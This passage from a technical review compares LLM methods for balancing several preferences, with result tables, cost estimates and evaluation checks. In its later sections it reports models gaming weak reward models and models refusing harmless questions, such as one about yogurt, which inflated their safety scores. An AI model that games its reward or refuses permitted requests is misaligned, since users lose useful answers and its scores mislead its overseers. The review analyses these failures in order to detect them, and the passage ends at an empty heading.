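Suppose the teacher asks for equal weights, the totals so far are 2 for expertise and 1 for accessibility, and the temperature is 1. The two expressions are 0.5 × exp(−2) = 0.068 and 0.5 × exp(−1) = 0.184. Dividing each by their sum gives new weights of about 0.27 for expertise and 0.73 for accessibility. If a physicist had asked for 80% expertise, the same totals would give 0.60 and 0.40. With a temperature of 10, the teacher's weights would change only slightly, to 0.48 and 0.52. A weight of zero always stays at zero.

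The merged distribution is

merged(token) ∝ combined(token) × p₁(token)^w₁ × … × p_K(token)^w_K

Here combined(token) is the token's probability under the combined prompt, and p_k(token) is its probability under description k alone. The combined prompt keeps the user's original weights throughout and helps keep the text coherent. The next table continues the three-word example, with invented probabilities for the combined prompt.

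| Next token | Combined prompt | Merged, equal weights | Merged, weights 0.27 and 0.73 | After amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical term | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Plain but accurate word | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Everyday word | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

Reweighting moves probability from the technical term to the everyday word. Amplification then ranks the everyday word first, because the descriptions raised its probability the most relative to the unprompted model.

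For the amplification, MATO reuses Amulet's formula and runs it for 80 steps. Working through the formula shows that the whole loop amounts to one multiplication:

final(token) ∝ merged(token) × (merged(token) / unprompted(token))^k

With the published settings, k is about 0.87 after 20 steps and 0.93 after 80, and it cannot exceed 1. Luo and colleagues suggest that too many steps may distort the result, but by this formula, steps beyond 80 could change very little.

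The formula also makes the output less random, regardless of what the descriptions say. Even if none of them had any effect, the everyday word would rise from 60% to about 93%, because merging and amplifying together raise the unprompted probabilities to the power of 2.93. If the software draws tokens at random, some of the improvement in quality may come from more predictable word choices.

### Long responses

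The totals are sums, so the gap between them can keep growing as the response gets longer, but the influence of the user's weights stays the same. If a physicist asks for 80% expertise and the temperature is 1, the two new weights become equal when the expertise total is about 1.4 ahead, whether the response is 50 tokens long or 500. In a long response, the new weights may therefore depend much more on the totals than on what the physicist requested.

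Luo and colleagues note that sums grow with length and preserve early imbalances. They compared the sum with two alternatives on 100 queries, using Qwen3-0.6B and scores from 1 to 5.

| How MATO combines the signals | Average score | Average of the lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.76 | 1.87 |
| Average over all tokens | 2.85 | 1.83 |
| Average that favours recent tokens | 2.88 | 1.90 |

An average per token is much smaller than a sum over more than 100 tokens. If the temperature stayed at 1, both averages must have moved the weights far less than the sum did, yet they performed about as well. With only 100 queries, the small differences in the lowest score could be due to chance.

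### What each part contributes

Luo and colleagues also removed parts of MATO to see how much each one helps, again on Qwen3-0.6B.

| Version | Average score | Average of the lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.99 | 1.87 |
| Without reweighting | 2.88 | 1.80 |
| Without amplification | 2.83 | 1.83 |
| Without either | 2.73 | 1.62 |

Reweighting and amplification largely overlap in their effect on balance. Reweighting raises the lowest score by 0.21 on its own, but by only 0.07 when added to amplification. Their effects on average quality are roughly additive. Even the full method leaves the lowest score well below the pass mark of 3, though this is the smallest model in the study and larger ones do much better.

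The differences are also uncertain. Luo and colleagues ran this test on a subset of their queries, but the full method's scores are identical to its scores on the complete set, so they may not come from the same queries as the other rows. On the 100 queries in the previous test, the full method averaged 2.76 instead of 2.99. That 0.23 gap is nearly as large as the effect of removing both parts, although the lowest score was 1.87 both times.

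### When the model misreads a description

Reweighting only helps if the totals show which preference the text has neglected. To check this, Luo and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score finished responses on each preference, and compared the scores with the totals. Across two Qwen3 models and both judges, the totals ranked the preferences in the same order as the judge 66–72% of the time, and correctly identified the best-served and worst-served preferences 76–83% of the time. The totals scored between 0.71 and 0.80 on a measure of how well they predict which preferences the judge rates higher, where 0.5 is chance. The larger model did better on most of these measures.

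The totals are therefore informative but often wrong. The test also compares one language model's interpretation of a description with another's, so it would miss any error they share. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't establish agreement with people or show that the signal is accurate for individual tokens.

They also reworded the instructions around the descriptions, and the resulting rankings agreed with the original ones 94% and 91% of the time. But they didn't reword the descriptions, so the test doesn't show whether "for a beginner" and "in plain language" would lead to similar texts.

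A more basic weakness is that MATO uses the same model to write the text and to score it. Suppose the model associates "for a beginner" with cheerful phrases and exclamation marks. Adding the description makes these more likely, so each one raises the accessibility total. MATO then shifts weight to expertise as though the text had served the beginner well, and the teacher gets a cheerful text with an unexplained scattering law. A reward model trained on beginners' judgements could catch this mistake, but MATO has no outside source of information.

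A description that the model doesn't understand at all hardly changes the token probabilities, so its total stays near zero while the others rise. If the expertise total reaches 5 and the other stays at 0, equal starting weights become 0.7% for expertise, which the model can follow, and 99.3% for the description it doesn't understand. The same happens with a preference that the model satisfies by default.

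One of Luo and colleagues' examples closely resembles the teacher's request. The user asks what quantum entanglement is and why it matters, with equal weights on expertise and accessibility. The two totals stay close together throughout the response, as intended. This shows that the method balanced its own estimates, but a physicist and a beginner would have to read the text to tell whether it works for both.

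Luo and colleagues suggest briefly training the model to follow preferences better before MATO steers it. That would bring back some of the training that written descriptions were meant to avoid.

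## Comparing the methods on balance, average quality and cost

Four papers compare several of these methods, and in each the researchers' own method came first: MATO for Luo and colleagues, RMOD for Son and colleagues, Swiss-Knife for Karmakar and colleagues, and MAESTRO for Lee and colleagues. The researchers also chose the starting model, the measures and the settings for the rival methods, so a narrow lead means little until independent researchers repeat the test. The ranking of the other methods is less prone to this bias because the researchers had no favourite among them.

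| Test | Model that writes | Prompts and objectives | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATO | Five models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters | 945 queries with four preferences each; HH-RLHF for helpfulness and humour | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5; reward models for HH-RLHF |
| RMOD | Gemma-2-2B | 1,024 HH-RLHF prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness; two other datasets | Reward models; GPT-4o for HH-RLHF |
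| Swiss-Knife | Qwen2.5-3B, with Qwen2.5-7B as scorer | 120 prompts at seven weight settings, for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness | Qwen2.5-32B |
| MAESTRO | LLaMA-2-7B | HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and Reddit summaries, with two or three objectives | Reward models |

### How much steering adds to a plain prompt

The next table covers two of the models in the MATO test. Each cell gives the average score, then the average of each response's lowest score, both out of 5.

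| Method | Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B, Claude | Llama-3.2-1B, GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences in the prompt | 3.66 / 2.34 | 3.09 / 1.89 | 2.78 / 1.69 | 2.40 / 1.50 |
| Plain prompt | 4.19 / 3.23 | 3.61 / 2.47 | 3.07 / 2.00 | 2.62 / 1.62 |
| Linear Alignment | 4.19 / 3.31 | 3.59 / 2.48 | 2.78 / 2.11 | 2.48 / 1.62 |
| OPAD | 4.28 / 3.39 | 3.70 / 2.57 | 2.99 / 1.88 | 2.59 / 1.67 |
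| MATO | 4.30 / 3.42 | 3.70 / 2.61 | 3.23 / 2.25 | 2.64 / 1.72 |

On Qwen3-8B, the plain prompt accounts for more than four-fifths of MATO's improvement in both measures, whichever judge scores the responses. MATO's lead over OPAD on that model is at most 0.04, which could be due to chance. However, OPAD's responses met the original request less well. GPT-4o rated them 4.14 for this, compared with 4.33 for MATO and 4.28 for the plain prompt.

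The smaller model seems to gain more from MATO, but the size of the gain depends on the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, MATO leads the plain prompt by 0.16 in average score and 0.25 in lowest score. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the leads are 0.02 and 0.10.

Balance and average quality mostly rise together in this test, unlike in the choice between answers A, B and C. These models start well short of the Pareto front, so a method can improve both. There are exceptions, such as Llama-3.2-1B with GPT-4o as judge, where Linear Alignment has a lower average than the plain prompt (2.78 against 3.07) but its lowest score is higher (2.11 against 2.00). A teacher would choose Linear Alignment over the plain prompt here if they cared more about the worse-served reader than about the average.

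Amulet did worse than the plain prompt on all four of the smaller models, although MATO reuses its amplification formula. Amplifying one signal for the whole list of preferences may do harm, even if amplifying separate signals helps. Or Amulet may have needed different settings for this task.

Steering still outperformed the plain prompt on a larger model, Qwen3-32B. With GPT-4o as the only judge, the plain prompt averaged 4.24, OPAD 4.57 and MATO 4.63. Their lowest scores were 3.92, 4.02 and 4.12, respectively. Oddly, the plain prompt's lowest score is 0.69 higher than on Qwen3-8B, while its average is only 0.05 higher.

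The number of preferences makes a clearer difference. Luo and colleagues varied it from two to ten and report these average scores:

| Preferences per query | Plain prompt | OPAD | MATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.31 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| 4 | 4.15 | 4.28 | 4.30 |
| 6 | 3.51 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| 8 | 3.10 | 3.15 | 3.36 |
| 10 | 2.97 | 2.99 | 3.15 |

With two preferences, as in the teacher's request, MATO adds 0.02 to the average. Luo and colleagues suggest that a plain prompt may be better for two to four preferences when speed matters. The comparison leaves out the lowest scores, so MATO might still improve balance for two preferences. The researchers drew the preferences at random, and a random pair may conflict less than expertise and accessibility do. Part of the steep fall between four and ten preferences probably comes from lists that no response could satisfy, since the collection includes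 opposites such as formal and informal.

### Worst-case weights against equal weights

RMOD's closest rival is the same block-by-block steering with fixed equal weights. Both versions use the same value functions and choose among 16 candidates for every 16 tokens, so a comparison between them isolates the effect of the worst-case weights. Son and colleagues also trained one model with GRPO and one with DPO, giving each objective half the weight. (They call the first MO-GRPO, a name that Ichihara and colleagues use for a different method.)

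| Method | Worst-case win rate, GPT-4o | Worst-case reward, reward models | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 59.1% | 1.27 | at most 27.7 |
| Model distilled from RMOD | 57.9% | 1.00 | 8.5 |
| Steering with equal weights | 57.6% | 1.12 | at most 28.1 |
| GRPO with equal weights | 54.6% | 0.78 | 336 |
| DPO with equal weights | 52.8% | 0.39 | 0.6 |

RMOD's win rate is 1.5 percentage points higher than that of equal weights. Each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so GPT-4o's scores don't establish that worst-case weights help. The gap is wider when measured by the reward models, but the value functions were trained using those same models.

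A further baseline makes the win rates harder to interpret. The researchers generated 16 complete responses and kept the one with the highest helpfulness reward, ignoring harmlessness. This won 58.5% of the comparisons, almost as many as RMOD. Perhaps GPT-4o usually scored helpfulness lower than harmlessness, because Gemma rarely writes anything harmful. Raising helpfulness alone would then raise the lowest score. The reward models, by contrast, scored harmlessness lower on average, so RMOD may have partly optimized an objective that GPT-4o already rated highly.

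GRPO training moved the model far from its starting point, while DPO hardly changed it. GRPO's divergence from the starting model was 336, about 40 times that of the distilled model. When the researchers restricted equal-weight steering to two candidates per 256-token block, its divergence was at most 0.3 and its worst-case reward was 0.39, the same as DPO's. DPO's low score is therefore a poor guide to what DPO could achieve with a weaker KL penalty or longer training.

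Results on the other datasets suggest that a method can balance objectives without lowering average quality. With five objectives on UltraFeedback, equal weights raised the other objectives at the expense of safety, and RMOD improved safety the most. When the researchers left safety out, RMOD achieved a higher average reward than equal weights on every remaining objective. This is surprising, because equal-weight steering picks the block with the highest predicted total at each step. Some of the predictions must have been wrong, or some of the highest-scoring blocks must have led to worse continuations.

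On ValuePrism, where the model comments on a situation in one sentence, the objectives were values such as autonomy, compassion and the right to life. As the number of values rose to ten, the worst-case reward fell for both RMOD and equal weights, but it remained higher with RMOD.

### Steering against combined specialists

Karmakar and colleagues compared Swiss-Knife with merged and mixed specialists, best-of-7 selection and ARGS, an earlier method that adds a reward model's score to each candidate token's score. The judge rated quality, safety and honesty from 0 to 1. Every column except the equal-weights one combines all seven weight settings.

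| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Harmonic mean | Harmonic mean at equal weights | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 | 0.800 | 0.580 |
| Untouched 7B model | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 | 0.753 | 0.495 |
| Best-of-7 | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 | 0.753 | 0.471 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 | 0.763 | 0.506 |
| ARGS | 0.607 | 0.972 | 0.586 | 0.685 | 0.705 | 0.396 |
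| MOD | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 | 0.446 | 0.163 |

Swiss-Knife had the highest harmonic mean at each of the seven settings. It also beat the unmodified model on 63% of paired responses, and statistical tests indicate that the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of its lead comes from quality, while its safety is slightly lower.

The cause of the lead is less certain. The "untouched model" in the table is the 7B scorer, not the 3B model that generates Swiss-Knife's text, so some of the difference may come from changing the model. Running the 3B model without steering would separate this effect from that of steering. Changing the model doesn't guarantee a good result, though, because the same 3B model also generated the much weaker responses in the test without normalisation.

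The overall harmonic mean is also unfair to Rewarded Soups because it penalizes the method for following uneven weights. When all the weight was on harmlessness, its merged model scored 0.998 for safety but only 0.41 for quality, which lowered the harmonic mean to 0.543. At equal weights, where balance is the goal, Rewarded Soups came second. Swiss-Knife did well on the overall measure partly because its responses hardly changed with the weights.

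### Trained models on a range of weights

MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume, averaged over five random seeds, on all three objective pairs in Lee and colleagues' test: harmlessness and helpfulness, humour and helpfulness, and the two summary objectives. On the first two pairs, which used BeaverTails, it also had the highest minimum scalarised return (the total at a method's weakest weight setting), the smallest preference gap and the highest inner product. Its inner product was not the highest on the summary pair.

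MAESTRO's lead was widest on BeaverTails. On humour and helpfulness, its front was about as good as that of Bone Soups, the strongest merging method. With three objectives, MAESTRO covered more of the range than the merging methods and Rewards-in-Context.

MAESTRO matched or beat MORLHF, which trained a separate model for each of the eleven weight settings. With perfect training and the same KL penalty, no model could earn a higher penalised reward at a given setting than the model trained for it. So at least some of the MORLHF models must have fallen short of their optimum, unless MAESTRO's smaller KL penalty explains the difference. Training on many weights may also have helped MAESTRO, as mixed rewards helped the specialists in Bone Soups.

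In Luo and colleagues' test of helpfulness and humour, MORLHF, Rewards-in-Context and MOD also gave smooth, evenly spread fronts, but their rewards were generally lower than those of methods that only steer or prompt the model. MATO had high rewards and a much better spread than the plain prompt or OPAD, but the paper shows this only in a chart, without a hypervolume or a measure of chance variation.

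The trained models' low rewards are strange, because the researchers trained them with the same two reward models that scored the test. Luo and colleagues suggest a mismatch between the training and test data, but both came from HH-RLHF. Too little training or a strong KL penalty could also explain the low rewards. The result gives more support to the idea that a 2025 model like Qwen3-8B responds well to instructions than to the idea that training for chosen weights must lower quality.

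Neither test measures how well a conditioned model balances two objectives within one response, because both use average rewards. A teacher choosing between MAESTRO and a plain prompt would need to know the lowest score each response receives, averaged across responses, when the objectives are weighted equally.

### Why the same method ranks high in one test and low in another

MORLHF did well on LLaMA-2-7B and poorly on Qwen3-8B. MOD did much worse than Rewarded Soups in the Swiss-Knife test, whereas Xie and colleagues had found the two about equal. Luo and colleagues found that Rewards-in-Context gave a smooth Pareto front, but Lee and colleagues found that MAESTRO beat it at every setting.

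The starting model accounts for some of this. Without further training, the older LLaMA-2-7B barely responds to preference weights in a prompt, whereas on Qwen3-8B a prompt alone produces most of the effect. This leaves more room for training to improve LLaMA-2-7B and gives steering by written descriptions a stronger starting point on Qwen3-8B. For a developer with a newer model, the MATO results are therefore more relevant than MAESTRO's lead over older baselines, though even Qwen3-32B is small next to the leading commercial models.

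The ranking of the methods can change when the same responses are scored differently. In the RMOD test, the distilled model narrowly beats equal-weight steering when GPT-4o is the judge but loses to it when the reward models score the responses. Rewards-in-Context did much worse when Lee and colleagues rescored its responses with reward models that weren't used in training.

Merging and mixing depend at least as much on the specialists as on the rule for combining them. Son and colleagues trained their specialists with GRPO, and both Rewarded Soups and MOD had a lower worst-case reward than equal-weight steering at all six weightings tested. Averaging parameters depends on the specialists staying close together, so it had little chance of working well if these drifted as far as the GRPO model in the table. Neither that test nor the Swiss-Knife test included Bone Soups, which uses skewed specialists.

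A method's rank also depends on the measure. In the Swiss-Knife table, Rewarded Soups ranks fourth of six by overall harmonic mean, but it ranks second at equal weights and second by hypervolume, where it is the strongest baseline.

Sometimes the implementation is the likeliest cause. With all the weight on one objective, Rewarded Soups and MOD should both reduce to the specialist for that objective and write equally good text. The Swiss-Knife results for those three settings are far apart:

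| All the weight on | Rewarded Soups | MOD |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| Honesty | 0.720 | 0.458 |
| Harmlessness | 0.543 | 0.473 |

The rule for combining specialists can't explain these gaps, because these settings involve no combining. The two baselines must have used different specialists or sampling settings, or one of them contained an error. MOD refused about two-thirds of the prompts, even though most settings gave weight to helpfulness or honesty. Its score of 0.474 is therefore weak evidence against the method of Shi and colleagues.

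There is also some doubt about which method MOD refers to in the MATO test. Luo and colleagues describe it as training several single-objective models and merging their logits, which is the method of Shi and colleagues. But they cite *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024), which mixes the logits of one aligned model with those of its starting model to adjust the strength of the KL penalty. This is probably a citation error, since the paper cites Shi and colleagues elsewhere. The difference may not matter much, because replacing the starting model with a second single-objective model turns one formula into the other.

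The MATO paper lists training times of 143.77 hours for MORLHF and 131.43 hours for MOD. If these totals cover six MORLHF models, one per weighting, and two MOD specialists, each MORLHF model trained for about 24 hours and each specialist for about 66. Longer training could have given the specialists an advantage or made them overfit their reward models, so differences in the results can't be attributed to the methods alone.

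### What each method costs

The hours and speeds below depend on the hardware, the model and the length of training, so only rows from the same test can be compared. The last column gives each method's generation time divided by that of a single ordinary model in the same test.

| Test | Method | Training hours | Generation speed | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATO | MORLHF | 143.77 | 0.05 seconds per token | 1 |
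| MATO | Rewards-in-Context | 3.4 | 0.05 seconds per token | 1 |
| MATO | MOD | 131.43 | 0.12 seconds per token | 2.4 |
| MATO | OPAD | 0 | 0.10 seconds per token | 2 |
| MATO | MATO | 0 | 0.16 seconds per token | 3.2 |
| RMOD | Single-response models | — | 0.32 seconds per 100 tokens | 1 |
| RMOD | Best-of-16 | — | 1.0 seconds per 100 tokens | 3.1 |
| RMOD | Steering with fixed weights | about 8 per pass through the data | 3.14 seconds per 100 tokens | 9.8 |
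| RMOD | RMOD | about 8 per pass through the data | 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens | 10.3 |
| Swiss-Knife | Untouched 7B model | — | 24.5 tokens per second | 1 |
| Swiss-Knife | MOD | — | 8.08 tokens per second | 3.0 |
| Swiss-Knife | ARGS | — | 4.05 tokens per second | 6.0 |
| Swiss-Knife | Swiss-Knife | — | 2.13 tokens per second | 11.5 |
| MAESTRO | MORLHF, eleven runs | 101.94 | — | — |
| MAESTRO | Rewarded Soups | 18.53 | — | — |
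| MAESTRO | Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | — | — |
| MAESTRO | Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | — | — |
| MAESTRO | Panacea | 20.37 | — | — |
| MAESTRO | MAESTRO | 8.95 | — | — |

Training hours from different tests aren't comparable. In the MATO paper, Rewards-in-Context takes far less time to train than the other trained methods, but in the MAESTRO paper it takes more than twice as long as MAESTRO.

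MAESTRO saves training time by requiring fewer runs. One MORLHF run took about 9.3 hours, as did training each specialist for Rewarded Soups, and MAESTRO's single run was only slightly shorter. A developer who needs only one fixed compromise would therefore save almost no time by training MAESTRO.

RMOD is 4% slower than steering with fixed weights, so nearly all the extra time it takes compared with an ordinary model is spent generating and scoring the candidates. It generates sixteen times as much text as an ordinary model but takes only ten times as long, because the hardware processes the candidates at the same time. A busy server would have less spare capacity for this.

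Swiss-Knife is faster with fewer scorers. With one adapter, it generates 4.83 tokens per second, more than twice its speed with three. With three, a 200-token explanation takes about 94 seconds, compared with 8 for the unmodified model. Changing the objectives takes almost no time, because swapping an adapter takes 0.05 milliseconds.

When the software runs each description in turn, MATO's time per token rises from 0.16 seconds with two preferences to 0.56 seconds with ten. Running the descriptions in parallel keeps it between 0.12 and 0.15 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for a plain prompt.

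Whether training saves time overall depends on how many responses the model then generates. In the MATO test, a 200-token response takes 22 seconds longer with MATO than with a trained model. At that rate, Rewards-in-Context would make up for its 3.4 hours of training after about 560 responses, and MORLHF would make up for the training of all its models after about 23,500. These estimates assume that training and generation use the same hardware and that the server generates one response at a time, and they ignore differences in quality.

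The same reasoning applies to distilling RMOD. The distilled model generates each response in a tenth of the time, but the developer first has to generate 16,000 responses with RMOD itself. Distillation saves time overall only after the distilled model has generated about 17,700 responses of similar length, or more if fine-tuning time is included. A school that needs a few thousand explanations would do better to use RMOD directly.

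### Which method to try first

Simple baselines often performed almost as well as the best method in these tests, so it makes sense to start with the simplest method that fits the situation and try a more complex one only if the first fails a test like the one described earlier.

| Situation | Try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four preferences in one answer, as for the teacher | A plain prompt | The lowest score within each response |
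| Six or more written preferences, with access to token probabilities | MATO, running the descriptions in parallel | Whether a second judge also sees the gain |
| One text that many people share, as in the museum | Many complete drafts from a plain prompt, with readers from each group choosing between them | Whether any draft is good enough for both groups |
| One fixed compromise and tens of thousands of responses | One MORLHF or MODPO run, or a model distilled from RMOD | Whether single responses are balanced, or only the averages |
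| Users who set their own weights on a stable list of objectives | A conditioned model such as MAESTRO | Whether the responses change with the weights |
| Specialist models that already exist | Averaging their parameters, or MOD if they have different architectures | Whether all the weight on one objective reproduces that specialist |
| Objectives that change often | A frozen model with one value function per objective | Whether users accept a response time about ten times as long |
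| Unknown weights, and an objective that must not fall behind | RMOD, with equal weights as the baseline | Which objective an independent scorer rates lowest |
| A commercial model that returns only text | A plain prompt, then best-of-K | Whether the selected drafts also look better to people |

Swiss-Knife could also suit objectives that change often, but it responds weakly to the weights, so it is a poor choice for users who want to adjust the trade-off. A developer considering it should first run the 3B model alone on the same prompts, because if the scoring is unnecessary, dropping it would make generation more than eleven times faster.

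## Checking whether a good result is real

A method can score highest in a comparison without giving users what they asked for. The table lists five checks, each for a different fault. Developers can run the first two on responses they already have, but the others mostly require new requests to the same model.

| Check | Fault it exposes | How the fault shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rescore with unseen reward models | The method exploits errors in its own scorers | Its lead shrinks or disappears |
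| Count refusals | Safety comes from not answering | High safety, low quality and refusals of harmless questions |
| Move the weights | The model ignores the weights | Scores stay flat or move the wrong way |
| Add preferences | The model drops some of them | Scores for the original preferences fall |
| Give contradictory instructions | The model hides the conflict | The response breaks an instruction without saying so |

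### Rescore with unseen reward models

Training favours whatever the reward models score highly, including responses that they overrate. Suppose the accessibility reward model overrates chatty text, and the language model produces answer D, a friendly reply with little content. D deserves 3 for expertise and 2 for accessibility, but the reward model gives it 10 for accessibility. At equal weights its total is 6.5, so it beats A and C, which get 6. Rescoring accessibility with a second reward model that lacks this fault would lower D's total to 2.5.

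Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023, cited in Karmakar et al.) showed that a reward model's score and the true quality diverge as optimisation continues. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation.

With several objectives, the fault may appear only at some weights. D loses to A once expertise gets more than about 54% of the weight, so a test at expert-leaning weights would not reveal the fault. The choice of rule also matters. The worst-case rule rejects D because D's lower score is only 3. But if the reward model overrates A's accessibility by 3 points, A's lower score rises from 3 to 6 and A overtakes B under that rule, while the same error adds only 1.5 to A's equally weighted total.

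Lee and colleagues rescored every method's existing responses for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO still had the best front on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. The front for Rewards-in-Context fell well inside those of the methods trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to its training, which ties the model to target scores from particular reward models. They show the results only in charts and only for this pair of objectives.

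Rescoring also exposed a fault that all the methods shared. When harmlessness had most of the weight, models trained on HH-RLHF refused questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The unseen harmlessness reward model penalised these refusals, but the original one rewarded them, so comparing the methods under the original scorer could not have revealed the fault.

Sometimes reading the responses is enough to check whether a good result is real. Luo and colleagues asked several models for a story about nuclear physics, with 70% of the weight on humour. The MORLHF model replied that it wasn't an expert and wasn't sure it should do that, then began to repeat itself. Rewards-in-Context gave a few sentences about the Big Bang and said it wasn't sure that was the kind of story the user wanted. MATO wrote about a scientist who tries to power the neighbourhood with breakfast cereal.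 The first two replies aren't funny, but they are short and casual, and the humour classifier tends to score such text highly. Luo and colleagues present these two as cases of models exploiting weak reward models, although they don't print the scores.

With 70% of the weight on helpfulness, the MORLHF model generated the false claim that the electromagnetic force helps hold protons and neutrons together. That force pushes protons apart. Neither of the two rewards measured accuracy, so a specialist would have to catch the error.

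The Swiss-Knife results also need rescoring, because the model that writes, the model that scores its candidates and the judge all belong to the Qwen2.5 family. Karmakar and colleagues list the single judge family as a limitation. Most of Swiss-Knife's lead comes from quality, which they say judges of this kind score less consistently than safety.

A reward model that was not used in training can still have the same faults as the one that was, especially if both were trained on similar comparisons. For the teacher's request, having specialists and beginners read a sample of the responses is a stronger check.

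### Count refusals

MOD had the highest safety score in the Swiss-Knife test, 0.991, and refused 66.6% of the prompts. The safety score is one minus the average of the toxicity and harmfulness ratings. Karmakar and colleagues left their refusal rating out of the score, but refusing still raises it because a refusal contains almost nothing toxic or harmful.

Many of MOD's refusals were unnecessary. The researchers chose 40 prompts for each of the three objectives, so even if all 40 harmlessness prompts deserved a refusal, MOD must have refused about half of the other 80. Swiss-Knife refused 27.5% of prompts, and the unmodified 7B model refused 29.9%.

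A lower refusal rate isn't always better. Karmakar and colleagues found that Swiss-Knife's random draw sometimes allowed mildly harmful text when the request should have been refused. Developers should therefore count refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately.

Someone has to judge which requests are harmful, because a dataset's reputation doesn't guarantee that its prompts are. Lee and colleagues describe the BeaverTails prompts as genuinely harmful and treat refusal as the correct response. But one of those prompts is the question about animals to hunt for fun, and a model could answer it with a list of legal game.

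Refusals also distort comparisons of safety. Suppose one method refuses 30% of prompts, and its answers to the rest average 0.90 for safety. If each refusal scores 1, its overall safety is 0.93. A method that answers everything at 0.92 looks less safe, although its answers are safer. Dropping refusals from the average can also favor the method that refuses, because if it refuses the hardest prompts, it is scored only on the easier ones. A fairer comparison uses the prompts that both methods answered.

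When a model is asked for an explanation, it usually refuses by evading the question, such as by telling the reader to ask a physicist. A beginner can read that answer easily, so it may score well for accessibility. Asking a question instead of answering also counts as an evasion, unless the request was unclear. MAESTRO's description of humour, for instance, includes the instruction to "ask quick clarifying questions".

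### Move the weights

Swiss-Knife was the best-balanced method at all seven weight settings, but its output hardly followed the weights. The overall rank correlation was 0.21, which is not significant, and the separate scores changed little.

| Weight on helpfulness / honesty / harmlessness | Quality | Honesty | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.799 | 0.651 | 0.955 |
| 0 / 100 / 0 | 0.787 | 0.649 | 0.965 |
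| 0 / 0 / 100 | 0.799 | 0.680 | 0.973 |
| 50 / 50 / 0 | 0.821 | 0.687 | 0.962 |
| 50 / 0 / 50 | 0.787 | 0.694 | 0.968 |
| 0 / 50 / 50 | 0.807 | 0.694 | 0.965 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.801 | 0.685 | 0.960 |

The honesty score was the lowest in the table when all the weight was on honesty, and tied for the highest when honesty had no weight and the other objectives were weighted equally. The correlation between weight and score, calculated from these rounded figures, is about 0.75 for safety, 0.05 for quality and −0.10 for honesty. Only the safety score tended to rise with its weight, and its full range was just 0.018.

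Karmakar and colleagues argue that the objectives still drive the output, because honesty fell sharply when they removed normalisation and the honesty scorer lost most of its influence. The table provides a more direct test, in which honesty averaged 0.675 over the three settings that gave it no weight and 0.679 over the other four. Since honesty scored almost the same without any weight, the larger fall probably had another cause.

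Rewarded Soups followed the weights at the expense of balance, unlike Swiss-Knife, which stayed balanced whatever the weights. Its harmonic mean varied by 0.220 across the settings, about eight times as much as Swiss-Knife's, mostly because it collapsed when harmlessness had all the weight. A test has to measure both how balanced a method's results are and how well they follow the weights.

A small preference gap can mislead in real results too. In the BeaverTails test for harmlessness and helpfulness, the gap was 1.25 for Panacea and 2.03 for Rewarded Soups. Their totals at the weakest setting were almost equal, at 0.32 and 0.29. Panacea's gap was smaller because its total at the strongest setting was lower, at about 1.56 compared with 2.33 for Rewarded Soups.

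Some methods, by design, keep an objective's target the same over a range of weights. *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that Rewards-in-Context sets an objective's target to the maximum as soon as its weight exceeds an equal share. With two objectives, raising the weight on expertise from 60% to 90% therefore changes only the accessibility target.

The scores in this check have to come from outside the method being tested. In an example from Luo and colleagues, the user gave 20% of the weight to evidence and 80% to implications. MATO's running total for implications rose above its total for evidence, as intended. But these totals are MATO's own estimates, so they can't show that a reader would notice the difference.

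### Add preferences

Neglecting one preference lowers the average score less when there are more preferences. With two equally weighted preferences, a response that scores 9 on one and 0 on the other averages 4.5. With ten, a response that scores 9 on nine of them and 0 on the other averages 8.1. A method that looks balanced with two preferences may therefore start neglecting some as more are added.

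Luo and colleagues tested MATO with two to ten preferences. Its average scores still fell as preferences were added, but by less than the plain prompt's. MATO's lead over the plain prompt was 0.02 with two preferences, peaked at 0.37 with six and fell to 0.18 with ten. The 0.02 lead is smaller than the 0.04 difference between the plain prompt's two scores with four preferences, 4.15 in this test and 4.19 in the main one, apparently on the same model.

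Contradictory lists probably explain part of the decline, since they quickly become more common as lists grow. Four preferences form 6 pairs and ten form 45. If 3% of pairs were contradictory, independently of each other, about 17% of the four-item lists and 75% of the ten-item lists would contain a contradiction. The preferences also come from only four categories, so a list of more than four must include at least two from the same category. The clearest opposites are within categories, such as concise and verbose or novice and expert. This may be why the plain prompt and OPAD lost the most between four and six preferences.

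The averages also don't show whether adding preferences makes the earlier ones harder to satisfy. Suppose a response scores 4.3 on each of two preferences, and eight harder ones are then added that score 2.8 each. The average falls to 3.1 even if the first two scores stay the same. A clearer test would start with the teacher's two preferences, expertise and accessibility, and keep reporting their scores as others are added one at a time. If those scores fall, the new preferences are interfering with the original two.

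Son and colleagues found that worst-case reward fell as they added values from ValuePrism, but part of that fall is arithmetic, because the lowest of many scores tends to be lower than the lowest of a few. If scores are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below. The useful measure is therefore the gap between a method's worst-case reward and the unsteered model's on the same list of values, and how that gap changes as the list grows.

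### Give contradictory instructions

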